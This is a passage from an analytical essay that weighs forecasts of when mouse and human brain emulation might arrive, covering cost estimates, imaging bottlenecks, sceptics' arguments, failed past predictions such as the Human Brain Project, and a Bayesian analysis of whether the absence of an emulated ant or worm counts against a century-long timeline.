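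An 84-fold gain would make a mouse brain feasible but not a human one. It would cut Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years for a mouse brain to about 1,200, roughly the work of 240 people for five years. If the work scales with volume, a human brain would still need nearly three million person-years. The software would have to improve roughly another thousandfold before a few hundred people could finish it in a decade.

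### Schons's dates

Schons gives the following estimates for the first convincing emulations.

| Brain | Date | Cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or larval fish | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | None stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten more years; ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years; ten times the cost |

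*State of Brain Emulation 2025* similarly says that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Schons calls his dates for mice and humans optimistic, and they depend on somebody first succeeding with a small brain. His margin for the human date extends to the late 2090s, not far short of Hanson's 2116. That date is also for a generic emulation assembled from many people's data, and he regards copying a particular person as a further, more speculative step. The late 2040s is therefore an optimistic date for something less than an em, and it conflicts less sharply with a median of 2125 than it first appears to.

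His cost estimates are also hard to reconcile. He estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, even if software did nearly all the proofreading. Yet he expects the first human emulation, which needs a connectome and much more, to cost tens of billions. Both estimates can be right only if microscopes and storage become much cheaper by the 2040s. His date depends on that fall in prices, which may well happen.

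Recording from living brains is a bigger gamble. The best current method records about a million neurons in a mouse, twice a second. Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 readings a second from every neuron, or 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and about 17 trillion for a human. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the ability to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, full recordings would be more than 50 years away for a mouse and about a century away for a human, even if physics allowed them.

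Schons's dates therefore depend on the shortcut that Zanichelli and colleagues propose, predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. In an encouraging result, Holler and colleagues measured synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same ones under an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses had stronger signals. But a model has to get more than synaptic strength right, and much less is known about the rules by which synapses change. Schons himself calls the approach speculative and thinks it has received surprisingly little research.

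The small-brain project would test that approach. For about $100 million, researchers could record and scan several insects or young fish, then find out which measurements improve a model. If a wiring diagram with a few molecular labels is enough, Schons's later dates become much more believable. Scanning costs would rise steeply if modellers need hundreds of labels per neuron, which he says is possible.

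### How much AI could speed this up

AI has already changed the parts of the work done on computers. Software aligns millions of images, traces neurons through them and finds the synapses. To fit a model of a neuron, researchers used to adjust its settings by trial and error until its output looked right. Newer simulators let them use the method that trains neural networks, which calculates how each setting contributes to the error and adjusts them all together.

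Machine learning can also replace some laboratory work. Tavakoli and colleagues stained mouse tissue for certain synaptic proteins and trained a neural network to predict the proteins' locations from cell structure alone. If such predictions hold up across a whole brain, technicians could skip some rounds of staining.

Most laboratory steps will not speed up so easily. Technicians have to fix the brain, cut it, swell it, stain it and photograph it. One expansion method takes four to five days from fixation to image, mostly because chemicals need time to act. A virus that carries a fluorescent label into neurons needs days or weeks to work, and breeding animals that make their own label can take years. Recording an hour of an animal's behaviour takes an hour. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google needed hundreds of attempts to get both a recording of 70,000 neurons and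 an electron-microscope scan from the same larval zebrafish.

For this reason Schons rejects the idea that fast AI progress makes his dates too cautious. He expects "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doubts that the gains will multiply through dozens of steps that each depend on the one before. Under Wellcome's plan for the mouse, for example, if AI did all the tracing and proofreading instantly and for free, the cost would fall at least 25-fold, from many billions of dollars to about $300 million. The schedule would shrink only from 17 years to five, because the microscopes would still need that long.

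Faster analysis could even lengthen the backlog of experiments, because an AI that proposes more models and hypotheses gives technicians more to test. The bottleneck then moves from analysis to experiments. A more capable AI might design better microscopes or run a laboratory full of robots, but it would still have to wait for tissue to absorb a stain.

According to figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, one team used an ordinary light microscope to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of expanded mouse tissue in 6.5 hours, at nearly the resolution that a connectome needs. Running all year, the microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so by this rough calculation, imaging one in a year would take almost 900,000 microscopes.

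A faster design already captures images at 56 times that rate, but so far only at a much coarser resolution. If engineers could combine its speed with the finer resolution, the number of microscopes needed would fall to about 16,000. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost roughly $3–4 billion, not counting staff, chemicals or extra rounds of staining. Electron microscopes would be far less practical. Twenty of the best could in theory scan a mouse brain in about four years, though nobody has done it. At that rate, scanning a human brain in a year would take 190,000 of them.

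These numbers also imply a minimum time for the most extreme version of the argument, in which a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) takes over the research. It could double the number of microscopes to halve the scanning time, but several other steps have to happen in order. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can measure how they change with activity. Scanning destroys the brain, and any molecule that technicians failed to label is lost for good, so a sensible project would scan at least one whole mouse and check that its emulation behaves like a mouse before scanning a person. This might take six months if every step worked the first time, but a year or more is more likely, and tests on monkeys would add more time.

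A year is much shorter than the century in Hanson's estimate, so anybody who expects superintelligence by the 2040s should think that human emulation could be possible within a few decades, regardless of trends in microscopes and proofreading. It is less clear whether anybody would still want to pay for it.

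## The case for longer than a century, or never

Some sceptics expect whole-brain emulation to take more than a century. Others think nobody knows enough to give a date, and a few think it will never happen. These positions need different evidence, so a good argument for one may not support the others.

### Possible, but later

Dobromir Rahnev, a neuroscientist who studies perception, answered a 15-year-old reader's question in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025). He fully expects mind uploading to become a reality, but he "would be shocked" if it worked within the next 100 years and thinks it might happen in 200.

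Rahnev thinks a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades, but he expects the main delay to come after scanning. Each neuron constantly adjusts how it works, so a model must include those adjustments as well as the wiring, and nobody knows how much detail it will need about the cell's internal workings. An uploaded person would also need a simulated body and surroundings, including a heartbeat and a daily rhythm. Rahnev notes that people regard sensory deprivation as a form of torture, and he expects that even small distortions in the simulated senses could do serious mental harm.

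Rahnev considers two shortcuts. The first is to work out how the brain computes and simulate only the essential parts. He thinks this would be easier than copying the brain, just as a carmaker who understands cars finds it easier to build a new one than to copy an old one blindly. Hanson argues the opposite, that copying is easier because engineers don't need to understand what they copy. But Rahnev also thinks the understanding needed for the first shortcut is very far off. The second is to replace a person's neurons with artificial ones, one at a time, but nobody can yet replace even one.

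Rahnev gives no calculation for either 100 or 200 years. A century from his essay is 2125, the year by which the median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey gave human emulation a 50% chance. His forecast differs from the survey's partly because he is forecasting the transfer of a conscious person into a convincing virtual world, while the survey's definition covered only the brain's inner workings and behaviour.

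His dates also depend on a specialist's judgement of how much work remains. Hanson relied on the same kind of judgement when he asked experienced AI researchers how far their field had come, and their answers implied a wait of centuries, which now looks much too long. Specialists who correctly identify what is missing can still misjudge how quickly others will supply it.

In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung gives a more specific reason for a long delay. He thinks emulation is manageable if neurons of the same type behave alike, because modellers then need only one model per type. But neurons can influence each other outside synapses. Molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse, may escape and drift to a neuron not connected to the sender. A connectome leaves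 out such signals. Seung thinks fairly simple equations might cover some of them. But if they are both essential and complicated, modellers might have to simulate every atom, which he rules out "unless your remote descendants survive for galactic time scales".

That last step skips several levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom list between wiring and atoms. A model that tracked chemical concentrations in small volumes of tissue, for example, could represent a drifting neurotransmitter without following its atoms. Such a model would still need more data and computing than a wiring diagram with cell models, so Seung's point is a good reason to expect delay, but it doesn't show that the delay must be longer than a century.

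### Too uncertain to date

Researchers disagree about what they would have to build. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who builds AI tools for mapping brain wiring, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no consensus on what "good enough" means. Some of his colleagues think recordings of activity would be enough, while others insist on biophysical accuracy. Alan Jasanoff, a professor at the same institute, finds it "hard to imagine how this could be done", though he adds "never say never". His colleague Ila Fiete thinks uploading could be possible. She points to studies that combined wiring diagrams with machine learning to infer what individual neurons do, but says nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole brain, where the function of most circuits is unknown.

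Even Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls it "absolutely unclear" how accurate a model must be to preserve a person's identity. Without knowing the required detail, a forecaster can't know how much computing power emulation needs, or when it will be available. The science writer John Horgan made that argument in *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* (Scientific American, 2010). Enthusiasts multiply the number of synapses by their signalling rate, get about a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, and wait for computers to reach that speed. Horgan objected that brains may also process information at levels above and below the neuron, in codes that change with experience. The enthusiasts' figure matches only the lowest estimate in the 2008 report, where estimates rise by many orders of magnitude as models include more detail.

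Responses to the 2024 survey suggest the same disagreement. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked whether sufficiently advanced science could read a memory from a static map of a brain that included its individual molecules; 45.6 per cent of respondents agreed and 32.1 per cent disagreed. Their estimates of the chance that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode some memories clustered around 75 per cent and around 10 per cent. The median of 41 per cent falls between these clusters and represents neither group. Estimates of when emulation will arrive may be similarly split around their medians.

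But ignorance about the required detail should widen a forecast in both directions. Suppose somebody gives emulation a 70 per cent chance by 2125 if the levels of detail that most modellers favour are sufficient, and a 5 per cent chance if they are not. If they think those levels are 60 per cent likely to suffice, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44 per cent. Lowering the 60 per cent to 40 gives 31 per cent, and raising it to 80 gives 57 per cent. These numbers are invented, but success by 2125 would not be shocking at any probability in that range. Rahnev says nobody knows how detailed a model must be, so he needs another reason to be so sure that a century is too short.

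### Not going to happen

Karl Friston of University College London is one of the few neuroscientists who say in public that emulation is impossible. According to Wright's 2026 article *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, Friston believes that the human connectome is far too complex for a computer ever to simulate fully, because synapses keep changing as a person interacts with the world. This is a real difficulty, since modellers need rules for those changes as well as a map. But an emulation only has to start from the brain's state at one moment and then change as a brain would, and Friston's reason doesn't show that computers can't follow the rules for those changes.

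Other objections concern consciousness. Friston also told Wright that it is "a category error" to infer experience from a simulation of a conscious system, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth has pointed out that a computer simulating a rainstorm does not get wet inside. Both may be right, which matters a great deal for anybody who hopes to survive as an upload. But Hanson's ems only have to do the work that people do, so these objections do not affect his date.

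Bangor University's *When will I be able to upload my brain to a computer?* raises more practical doubts, and concludes that uploading probably won't be possible "for a good while, if ever". It doubts that anyone will find the time and resources to map a whole human brain, which is a forecast about resources. It also argues that there is no right age to be scanned, because a young person's upload would lack the memories of later life and an old person's might have dementia. That could deter customers, but it wouldn't prevent a first emulation, which needs only one volunteer.

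Tyler Cowen answered "no" because he saw no sign from neuroscientists or in market prices that ems were coming, not because of any theory of the brain. His Marginal Revolution post called this "a sort of punting", since he thinks it is very often right to defer to specialists outside one's own field. He also thought the people who predicted ems shared an early love of science fiction.

Cowen argued that if investors expected ems to transform the economy, prices just before the change would reflect that expectation. Investors would anticipate those prices a little earlier, and so on back to the present. He therefore expected to see some trace in hundred-year bonds, or speculation like the 1999–2000 rush into internet grocery delivery, but in energy companies or em-producing firms. He found neither. He also noted that Hanson himself considers market prices the best arbiter of truth.

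Hanson also used his comparison with phones, on Overcoming Bias, to respond to the point about prices. He wrote that people reasonably foresaw mobile phones and smartphones many decades ahead, yet phone companies' share prices showed little sign of either technology several decades before it took off. He thought betting markets on the technologies themselves would have shown that they were coming, but nobody had set up such markets.

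Arithmetic supports Hanson's view of bonds, at least for distant dates. If a hundred-year bond pays 5 per cent a year and sells at face value, everything it pays after year 80 contributes only about 2 per cent of today's price, because of discounting. If investors saw an even chance that ems would arrive in year 80 and make all later payments worthless, the price would fall by about 1 per cent, too little to distinguish from other movements in bond prices. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, the fall would be nearly 5 per cent, which is still easy to miss. But if they saw an even chance of ems in year 30, the price would fall by about 12 per cent at the higher rate and 21 per cent at the lower. Cowen's bonds are therefore some evidence that investors did not expect emulation within a few decades, but almost no evidence about whether they expected it within a century.

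Neuroscientists' silence is weak evidence too. Hanson chose examples that succeeded, and phone experts in 1960 presumably also didn't mention many inventions that never arrived. If experts rarely discuss the distant future, their silence doesn't help us tell which technologies will work.

The views of a few acquaintances are also a poor guide to what a profession thinks. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to guess what other neuroscientists would say about memories in preserved brains. The guesses closely followed the respondents' own answers (a correlation of 0.76), although opinions varied widely. Researchers may also have a social reason to stay silent about emulation. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulating small animals, said in a talk quoted by the McGovern Institute that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions emulation, while people in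 Boston tend to look suspicious.

Only about one in ten of the neuroscientists surveyed since then gave human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening. Sceptics may have been less likely to respond, but "never" is now hard to defend under Cowen's own rule of deferring to specialists. The survey did not cover his doubt that ems will become the dominant form of civilization, and neuroscientists have no special knowledge of that question.

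### Forecasts that came too early

Sceptics can also point to a poor record of predictions. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years", a remark Terry Sejnowski quotes in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. Markram led the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 as a partnership between his university in Lausanne and IBM. His team built unusually detailed cell models, dividing each neuron into hundreds of electrical compartments, but had no connectome to show how to join the neurons. According to Seung, they assumed that wherever two neurons' branches touched, a synapse formed with a certain probability, though researchers had already found exceptions to this rule.

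IBM soon had a competing project. On 18 November 2009, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha presented a simulation with roughly as many neurons and synapses as a cat's brain, for which his team won the Gordon Bell prize in supercomputing. Five days later, Markram denounced the work in a letter to IBM's chief technology officer, calling it "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity", as quoted in eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. Levitin also used the ant as a benchmark seven years later.

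Markram and Modha disagreed about what counts as a model of a brain. As Sejnowski explained in Scientific American, Modha's neurons had only a cell body and simplified spikes, whereas Markram's had branches and many types of ion channel. Both simulations ran much slower than real time. Horgan, citing Sejnowski, added that neither had senses or muscles and that their activity resembled that of a brain asleep or having a seizure. By 2012 Modha's group had announced a simulation with 530 billion simple neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has, but the group had not emulated any animal.

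Seung thought Markram had damaged his own case. He wrote that anybody can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and that Blue Brain had no clear test of success either. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) likewise reported that the dispute had cast doubt on all brain simulation.

Markram nevertheless founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. He said it could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes what followed. In 2014 the three-person executive committee, which included Markram, cut much of the research on cognition. Eighteen laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. In early 2015 the project's board voted to replace the committee with a larger one. The project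 had expected €1 billion but received €607 million. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

The Human Brain Project did produce a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions and a detailed map, with around 5 million neurons, of part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. Its scientists also built personalised brain models to help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures, and began testing them in a trial that recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. Much of this work is available through EBRAINS, an online research platform that grew out of the project. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that a panel for the European Commission reached a "strongly positive" verdict on the project, though EBRAINS is not a neutral source. Even so, the project fell far short of its founder's target.

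Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Schons cites one of its partial rat models, which had 4.2 million neurons. That is about 2 per cent of the neurons in a rat's brain, by his figures for rodents, and about one twenty-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

People still make very early forecasts. In 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes a neuroscientist who replied that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, "not just cool visuals". Wright reports that the company expects to simulate a whole mouse connectome within two years, but researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect that mapping one will take another 10 to 15 years.

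Short forecasts may be common partly because they attract money. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the Human Brain Project, doubted that it would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". This is a reason to distrust dates, including current ones, from people raising funds for emulation. It applies much less to Hanson, who was selling a book that he thought hardly depended on the date.

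Markram's failure to deliver emulation within the ten years he promised is weak evidence about whether it will arrive within a century. Someone who in 2009 was certain that emulation would arrive within a hundred years, and thought every year equally likely, would have had a median date of 2059. Ten years without success would have moved that date only to 2064. In Sandberg's model, just 2.4 per cent of successful runs produced emulation before 2040, so Markram's failure was almost certain on those assumptions too and should change the estimate very little.

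The reasons for the failure are more informative than the missed deadline. Markram had supercomputers, hundreds of millions of euros and some of the most detailed cell models in the world, but no wiring diagram of the tissue he was modelling. He also had no test that an early version could fail, so after a decade of work it was hard to tell how close his teams were to their goal.

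## Should an emulated ant already exist?

Levitin's remark about ants fills one sentence of his review, but it amounts to a complete argument:

1. If human emulation were going to arrive within about a century, somebody would have emulated an ant by 2016.
2. By 2016, nobody had emulated an ant.
3. So human emulation will take longer than about a century.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes the second. The first premise contains a hidden assumption that ants would be emulated at least a hundred years before people. If the gap could be shorter, a human emulation in 2116 would be compatible with an ant emulation in 2030 or 2060.

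The argument shouldn't depend on ants in particular. Zanichelli and colleagues cover five species that most emulation research uses and list ants among the many they had to leave out. A laboratory able to emulate an insect would probably start with a fly, so "ant" is best read as any brain of about that size.

### How long the gap would have to be

The popular figure for an ant is 250,000 neurons. A human has 86 billion, which is 344,000 times as many, or 18.4 doublings. If the size of brain that researchers can emulate doubles every d years, an ant emulation should arrive 18.4 × d years before a human one. The table applies this to Hanson's 2116, the 2064 median of Sandberg's model, and 2048, which stands in for Schons's "late 2040s".

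| Doubling time | Ant due if human arrives in 2116 | If human arrives in 2064 | If human arrives in 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2098 | 2046 | 2030 |
| 3 years | 2061 | 2009 | 1993 |
| 5 years | 2024 | 1972 | 1956 |
| 8 years | 1969 | 1917 | 1901 |
| Ant due before 2016 if doubling takes longer than | 5.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

Levitin's first premise is therefore true only if the doubling time is longer than about 5.4 years. This threshold changes little with the insect's neuron count. At 50,000 neurons, the low end for ants, it is 4.8 years. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives 100,000 to a million cells as the usual range for insect brains, and at a million the threshold is 6.1 years.

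The missing ant is a bigger problem for people who expect human emulation soon. Anyone who expects it by 2048 has to assume that the size of brain we can emulate doubles at least every 1.7 years, or an ant would already have been emulated by 2016. Schons's dates imply even faster growth. He expects an emulated fly or larval fish between about 2029 and 2034 and an emulated human in the late 2040s, which would require a doubling every nine to twelve months.

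Measuring a doubling time for emulation would require emulations of at least two brains of different sizes, and nobody has emulated even one, but there are records for parts of the work. The largest complete connectome grew from the worm's 300 neurons in 1986 to the fly's 139,255 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. The ability to record from living brains has doubled at the same rate, growing fivefold per decade. The cost of mapping a neuron has halved about every 5.3 years.

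If human emulation arrives in 2116 and the doubling time is 4.3 years, ant emulation would arrive in about 2037. With a doubling time of 5.3 years, it would arrive in about 2019. Both dates are after Levitin's review, so on these trends an emulated ant was not yet due when he wrote it, though at the slower rate it was due only three years later.

### Where neuron counts mislead

The calculation assumes that a brain with twice as many neurons is twice as hard to emulate. That is roughly true of imaging, storage and computing, but not of discovering the rules that govern how neurons respond to signals and change with experience. As *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues, researchers mostly have to discover those rules once for the whole field, rather than again for each brain.

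A two-part version of Sandberg's formula allows for this. Let R be the year when researchers know the rules well enough, and S(N) the year when they can scan and run a brain of N neurons. An emulation of that brain arrives in whichever year is later:

T(N) = max(R, S(N))

Suppose the equipment for emulating an ant is ready in 2020, the equipment for a human in 2080, and the neuroscientific rules needed for both in 2090. The two emulations could arrive almost together in 2090, and the lack of an ant emulation during the previous seventy years would not have helped predict when the human one would arrive. Neuroscience was the last requirement met in 35 per cent of Sandberg's simulation runs.

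A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares emulation to picking a lock. If an advanced civilization had locked its nanotechnology in a room nearby, better lock picks would produce no nanotechnology until the door opened. Emulation could progress the same way because its builders copy a finished mechanism instead of designing one in stages.

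The comparison works only if the same obstacle holds back the emulation of every brain. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, points out that the worm's neurons seem to produce few spikes and to rely on smaller changes in voltage. If each species needs many rules of its own, R is a different date for each, and an ant emulation could be late without a human one being late, or the reverse.

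Even brains with the same number of neurons can differ in how hard they are to emulate. *A single-cell transcriptomic atlas tracking the neural basis of division of labour* reports that Kenyon cells, which belong to the insect's main centre for learning and memory, make up about 24 per cent of brain cells in pharaoh ants and 5 per cent in fruit flies. A model with fixed synapses would therefore leave out more of what an ant's brain does than of what a fly's does, so a good fly emulation might not lead directly to an ant emulation.

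Larger brains also tend to have larger neurons. Schons writes that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a big mouse neuron, roughly a hundred times as long. If that were typical of mammals, it would add between six and seven doublings to the gap between ant and human, and an emulated ant would have been due before 2016 at any doubling time longer than about four years. The real average is lower because most of a mouse's neurons are tiny. Even so, counting neurons understates the gap in proofreading work, which favours Levitin.

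Small size makes recording harder in some ways. The worm has the smallest nervous system of any common laboratory animal, but its head is only 50 micrometres wide and swings by nearly twice that width every second as it crawls. The best recordings capture about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. Schons uses this to answer critics who cite the lack of a worm emulation. He adds that recording methods often fail to transfer between species, because researchers may lack the genetic tools to make a species' neurons glow, or the animal may not tolerate being held under a microscope.

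Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, went further. Jeff Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011) quotes him as saying that a well-mapped piece of mammal brain might be far easier to emulate than the worm, because nobody knew whether many of the worm's synapses excite or inhibit the next cell. Stephen Larson, who coordinates the worm-modelling project OpenWorm, replied that no piece of mammal brain was known in a fraction of the worm's detail, and that a modeller can control a whole worm's inputs much more easily than those of tissue cut off from the rest of its brain.

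Larson was probably right about whole brains. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that, with current methods, light penetrates only about 750 micrometres into tissue. Among the usual laboratory animals, only worms, larval zebrafish and flies have brains thin enough to record in full. If modellers need full recordings to learn the rules, they will have to learn them in small animals. So Levitin was right to expect small brains first, but that doesn't show whether the gap will be a century or a few years.

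### What neuroscientists' dates imply

The 2024 survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues provides another check on the hidden premise. Its median dates for emulation are 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The neuron count doubles 17.8 times from the worm (302) to the mouse (70 million), and 10.3 times from the mouse to the human (86 billion). Dividing the years between the dates by the number of doublings gives the following rates.

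| Confidence | Years per doubling, worm to mouse | Years per doubling, mouse to human |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 50 per cent | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| 90 per cent | 2.2 | 10.2 |

At every level of confidence, respondents expected each doubling to take about five times as long after the mouse as before it. Rounding doesn't explain the difference. Even with the largest possible rounding error in every median, each doubling would take between 0.6 and 1.7 years before the mouse and between 3.9 and 7.5 years after it.

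At first sight this pattern looks backwards. Respondents allowed 20 years to get from a worm to a mouse, a vertebrate with new cell types and over 200,000 times as many neurons. They allowed 60 years to get from a mouse to a human, which is also a mammal and has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse.

The two-part formula can explain the gaps between the survey's dates. If a worm emulation is held up only by the missing rules, equipment for larger brains keeps improving in the meantime, so a mouse emulation can follow soon after the rules are known. A human emulation then has to wait for equipment of sufficient scale. At 5.8 years per doubling, the equipment for an ant would have been ready in about 2017, but the rules would not be known until around 2045, going by the survey's date for the worm. A simple interpolation between worm and mouse gives about 2056 for an ant of 250,000 neurons.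 Either way, someone who accepts the survey's dates had no reason to expect an emulated ant by 2016.

There are also reasons unrelated to neuron counts to expect the last step to be slow. Researchers can record from a person's neurons only in clinical settings and from tiny areas, whereas they can breed mice for these experiments. The test is also harder, because the survey's definition required behaviour that nobody could tell apart from the original's, and people are much better at noticing something wrong with a person than with a worm.

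The pattern may also arise partly because respondents chose a date that felt right for each animal without considering the rate of progress those dates implied. The survey shows that a century-long estimate for human emulation can be consistent with a late date for insect emulation, but it doesn't show that respondents had a theory of why.

### How far a missing ant should move a forecast

A missing ant is evidence against human emulation by 2116 if an ant would have been more likely to exist by now had human emulation been on course. The size of the effect depends on how much more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this precise. Let H be the claim that human emulation will arrive by 2116, and E the fact that no ant emulation existed in 2016. Then

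P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on H and thinks a serious attempt to emulate an ant by 2016 would have had a 60 per cent chance of success if H is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. These figures are only illustrative, and the 60 per cent is generous to Levitin. The forecaster's updated odds depend heavily on whether anyone made such an attempt.

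| What the forecaster believes about attempts | Chance of no ant if H is true | Chance of no ant if H is false | New probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously tried, and success was 95 per cent likely under H | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Somebody seriously tried, and success was 60 per cent likely under H | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| There is a one-in-four chance that somebody seriously tried | 85% | 97.5% | 47% |
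| Nobody seriously tried | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The top row is close to what Levitin's sentence assumes, and in that case the lack of an emulated ant almost settles the question. In the bottom row it has no effect, because an emulation that nobody attempts won't exist, however easy it would have been.

Researchers may have stayed away because they judged the problem hopeless. Their absence would then be evidence against H, which helps Levitin a little. If the chance that nobody would try was 70 per cent under H and 80 per cent otherwise, the forecaster should go from 50 per cent to 47, still a small change for an argument that began as a refutation.

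### Money, careers and tools

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even including overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts spending on emulation itself in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The $100 million that Schons suggests for a first convincing emulation of a small brain therefore equals several years of spending across the whole field.

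An emulated ant would also have few buyers. An employer would pay for an emulated person who can do a human's job, but there is no comparable job for an emulated ant. Companies usually build a product as soon as they can make money from it. Without that incentive, an emulated ant might not exist even if it were feasible.

Academic careers also discourage brain emulation, even though scientists do many things that nobody will buy. David Dalrymple, who tried to emulate the worm at MIT, later explained that a good project for a young researcher advances one specialty, yields an explanation or a reusable method, and has some plausible connection to a disease. Emulating a worm needed advances in at least six specialties at once, from genetics to computer vision. A partly finished emulation was not much of a publication, and doctors do not study worms to cure human brain disorders.

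Governments funded brain simulation but neglected the small brains where an emulation could have been checked against a living animal. The Human Brain Project received €607 million, far more than any small-animal project. One commenter on *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* contrasted the Human Brain Project's unrealistic goals with OpenWorm's unrealistic funding, and asked what $50 million over three years might have achieved for worm simulation.

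The tools also arrived late. According to Asterisk, earlier efforts failed because in 2013 the methods for seeing what happens inside living neurons either did not exist or were not ready for practical use. Before that, researchers placed electrodes on individual neurons by hand and could manage about three at once. Between 2013 and 2015, a team at the Janelia research campus developed brighter proteins that glow when a neuron is active. New microscopes in 2014 and 2015 were fast enough to track that activity through a whole small brain. If these tools were necessary, a serious attempt to emulate an insect could hardly have started much before Levitin wrote his review.

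Schons says that slicing, imaging and tracing work on most brains, so a method that maps a fly cheaply will also help with a mouse. Such shared tools shorten the gap between emulating small brains and emulating large ones, as one would expect if the same missing inventions had held them all back. Recording methods transfer less well, for the reasons he gives above, and a new animal often needs its own breakthrough.

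Another commenter on the same post compared emulation to landing rockets. Airliners could land automatically in 1964, but SpaceX did not land a rocket on its tail after a launch until 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised such a landing by 1980 and failed, nobody should have concluded that it would take centuries. A reply pointed out that the experimental DC-X rocket had landed on its tail in 1993 on a budget of $60 million. The delay before that was due more to priorities than to difficulty. But rocket engineers already understood the physics of landing, while worm researchers lacked basic facts about the synapses they wanted to model.

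### The worm was tried

The argument from neglect has an obvious weakness, because people did try to emulate a smaller animal, the worm, whose connectome has been available since 1986. Kaufman lists a planned full model at the University of Oregon in the late 1990s, another project in 1998 that seems to have stopped after an initial report, and a third at Hiroshima University around 2004. By 2011, OpenWorm and Dalrymple's project had also started.

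*No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021) reports that Dalrymple gave a 76 per cent chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8 per cent chance by January 2020. No such simulation existed by either date. He had left the project in 2012, and later said that he would not have had to cancel it when he did if he'd had a million dollars in seed money.

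That history can support either side. An expert on the problem was wrong about something he considered 500 times more likely than not, which suggests that insiders underestimate how hard emulation is. But he never built the automated device that was supposed to disturb thousands of individual neurons and record the results, so his plan was never tested. The money he lacked was about a thousandth of what the European Union had planned to spend on the Human Brain Project.

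Specialists disagree about whether the earlier efforts count as real attempts. Asterisk describes more than 25 years of trying and failing. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), in which neuroscientists propose to model the worm from its molecules upwards, calls the worm a test bed for "a first actual attempt". People proposing a new project have a reason to discount old ones, but the earlier efforts were mostly by small teams that ran out of money or moved on, which fits the neuroscientists' description better than it fits a sustained failure. If such efforts had a 20 per cent chance of success under H and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, their failure would lower the probability of H only from 50 to 47 per cent.

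Kaufman was much more pessimistic. In 2011 he guessed that emulating the worm would take ten more years, or 25 in all, and that emulating a human would take about a hundred times as much discovery. That gave 2,500 years, which he cut to 250 by assuming that early success would attract ten times the effort. This calculation measures difficulty by how many years a few people spent working. If success attracted a hundred times the effort, the same formula would give 25 years. Each year that nobody funds the worm work also adds ten years to the human estimate, even if nobody has learned anything new about brains.

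Unlike the ant, the worm is still a problem for Hanson's estimate. A human brain is about 28 doublings larger than a worm's nervous system. If human emulation arrives in 2116 and the size of brain that can be emulated doubles every 4.3 years, as it has for connectomes, a worm emulation should have arrived in the mid-1990s. By then, computers could easily run 300 simple neurons, and researchers already had the wiring. Scale therefore cannot explain the delay, so researchers must have lacked knowledge of how the neurons work and the recordings needed to get it. This weakens Levitin's assumption that size determines when small brains can be emulated. It also means that the date of human emulation depends heavily on cell models, for which Hanson offered no forecasting method.

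## What has been achieved with worms, flies and ants

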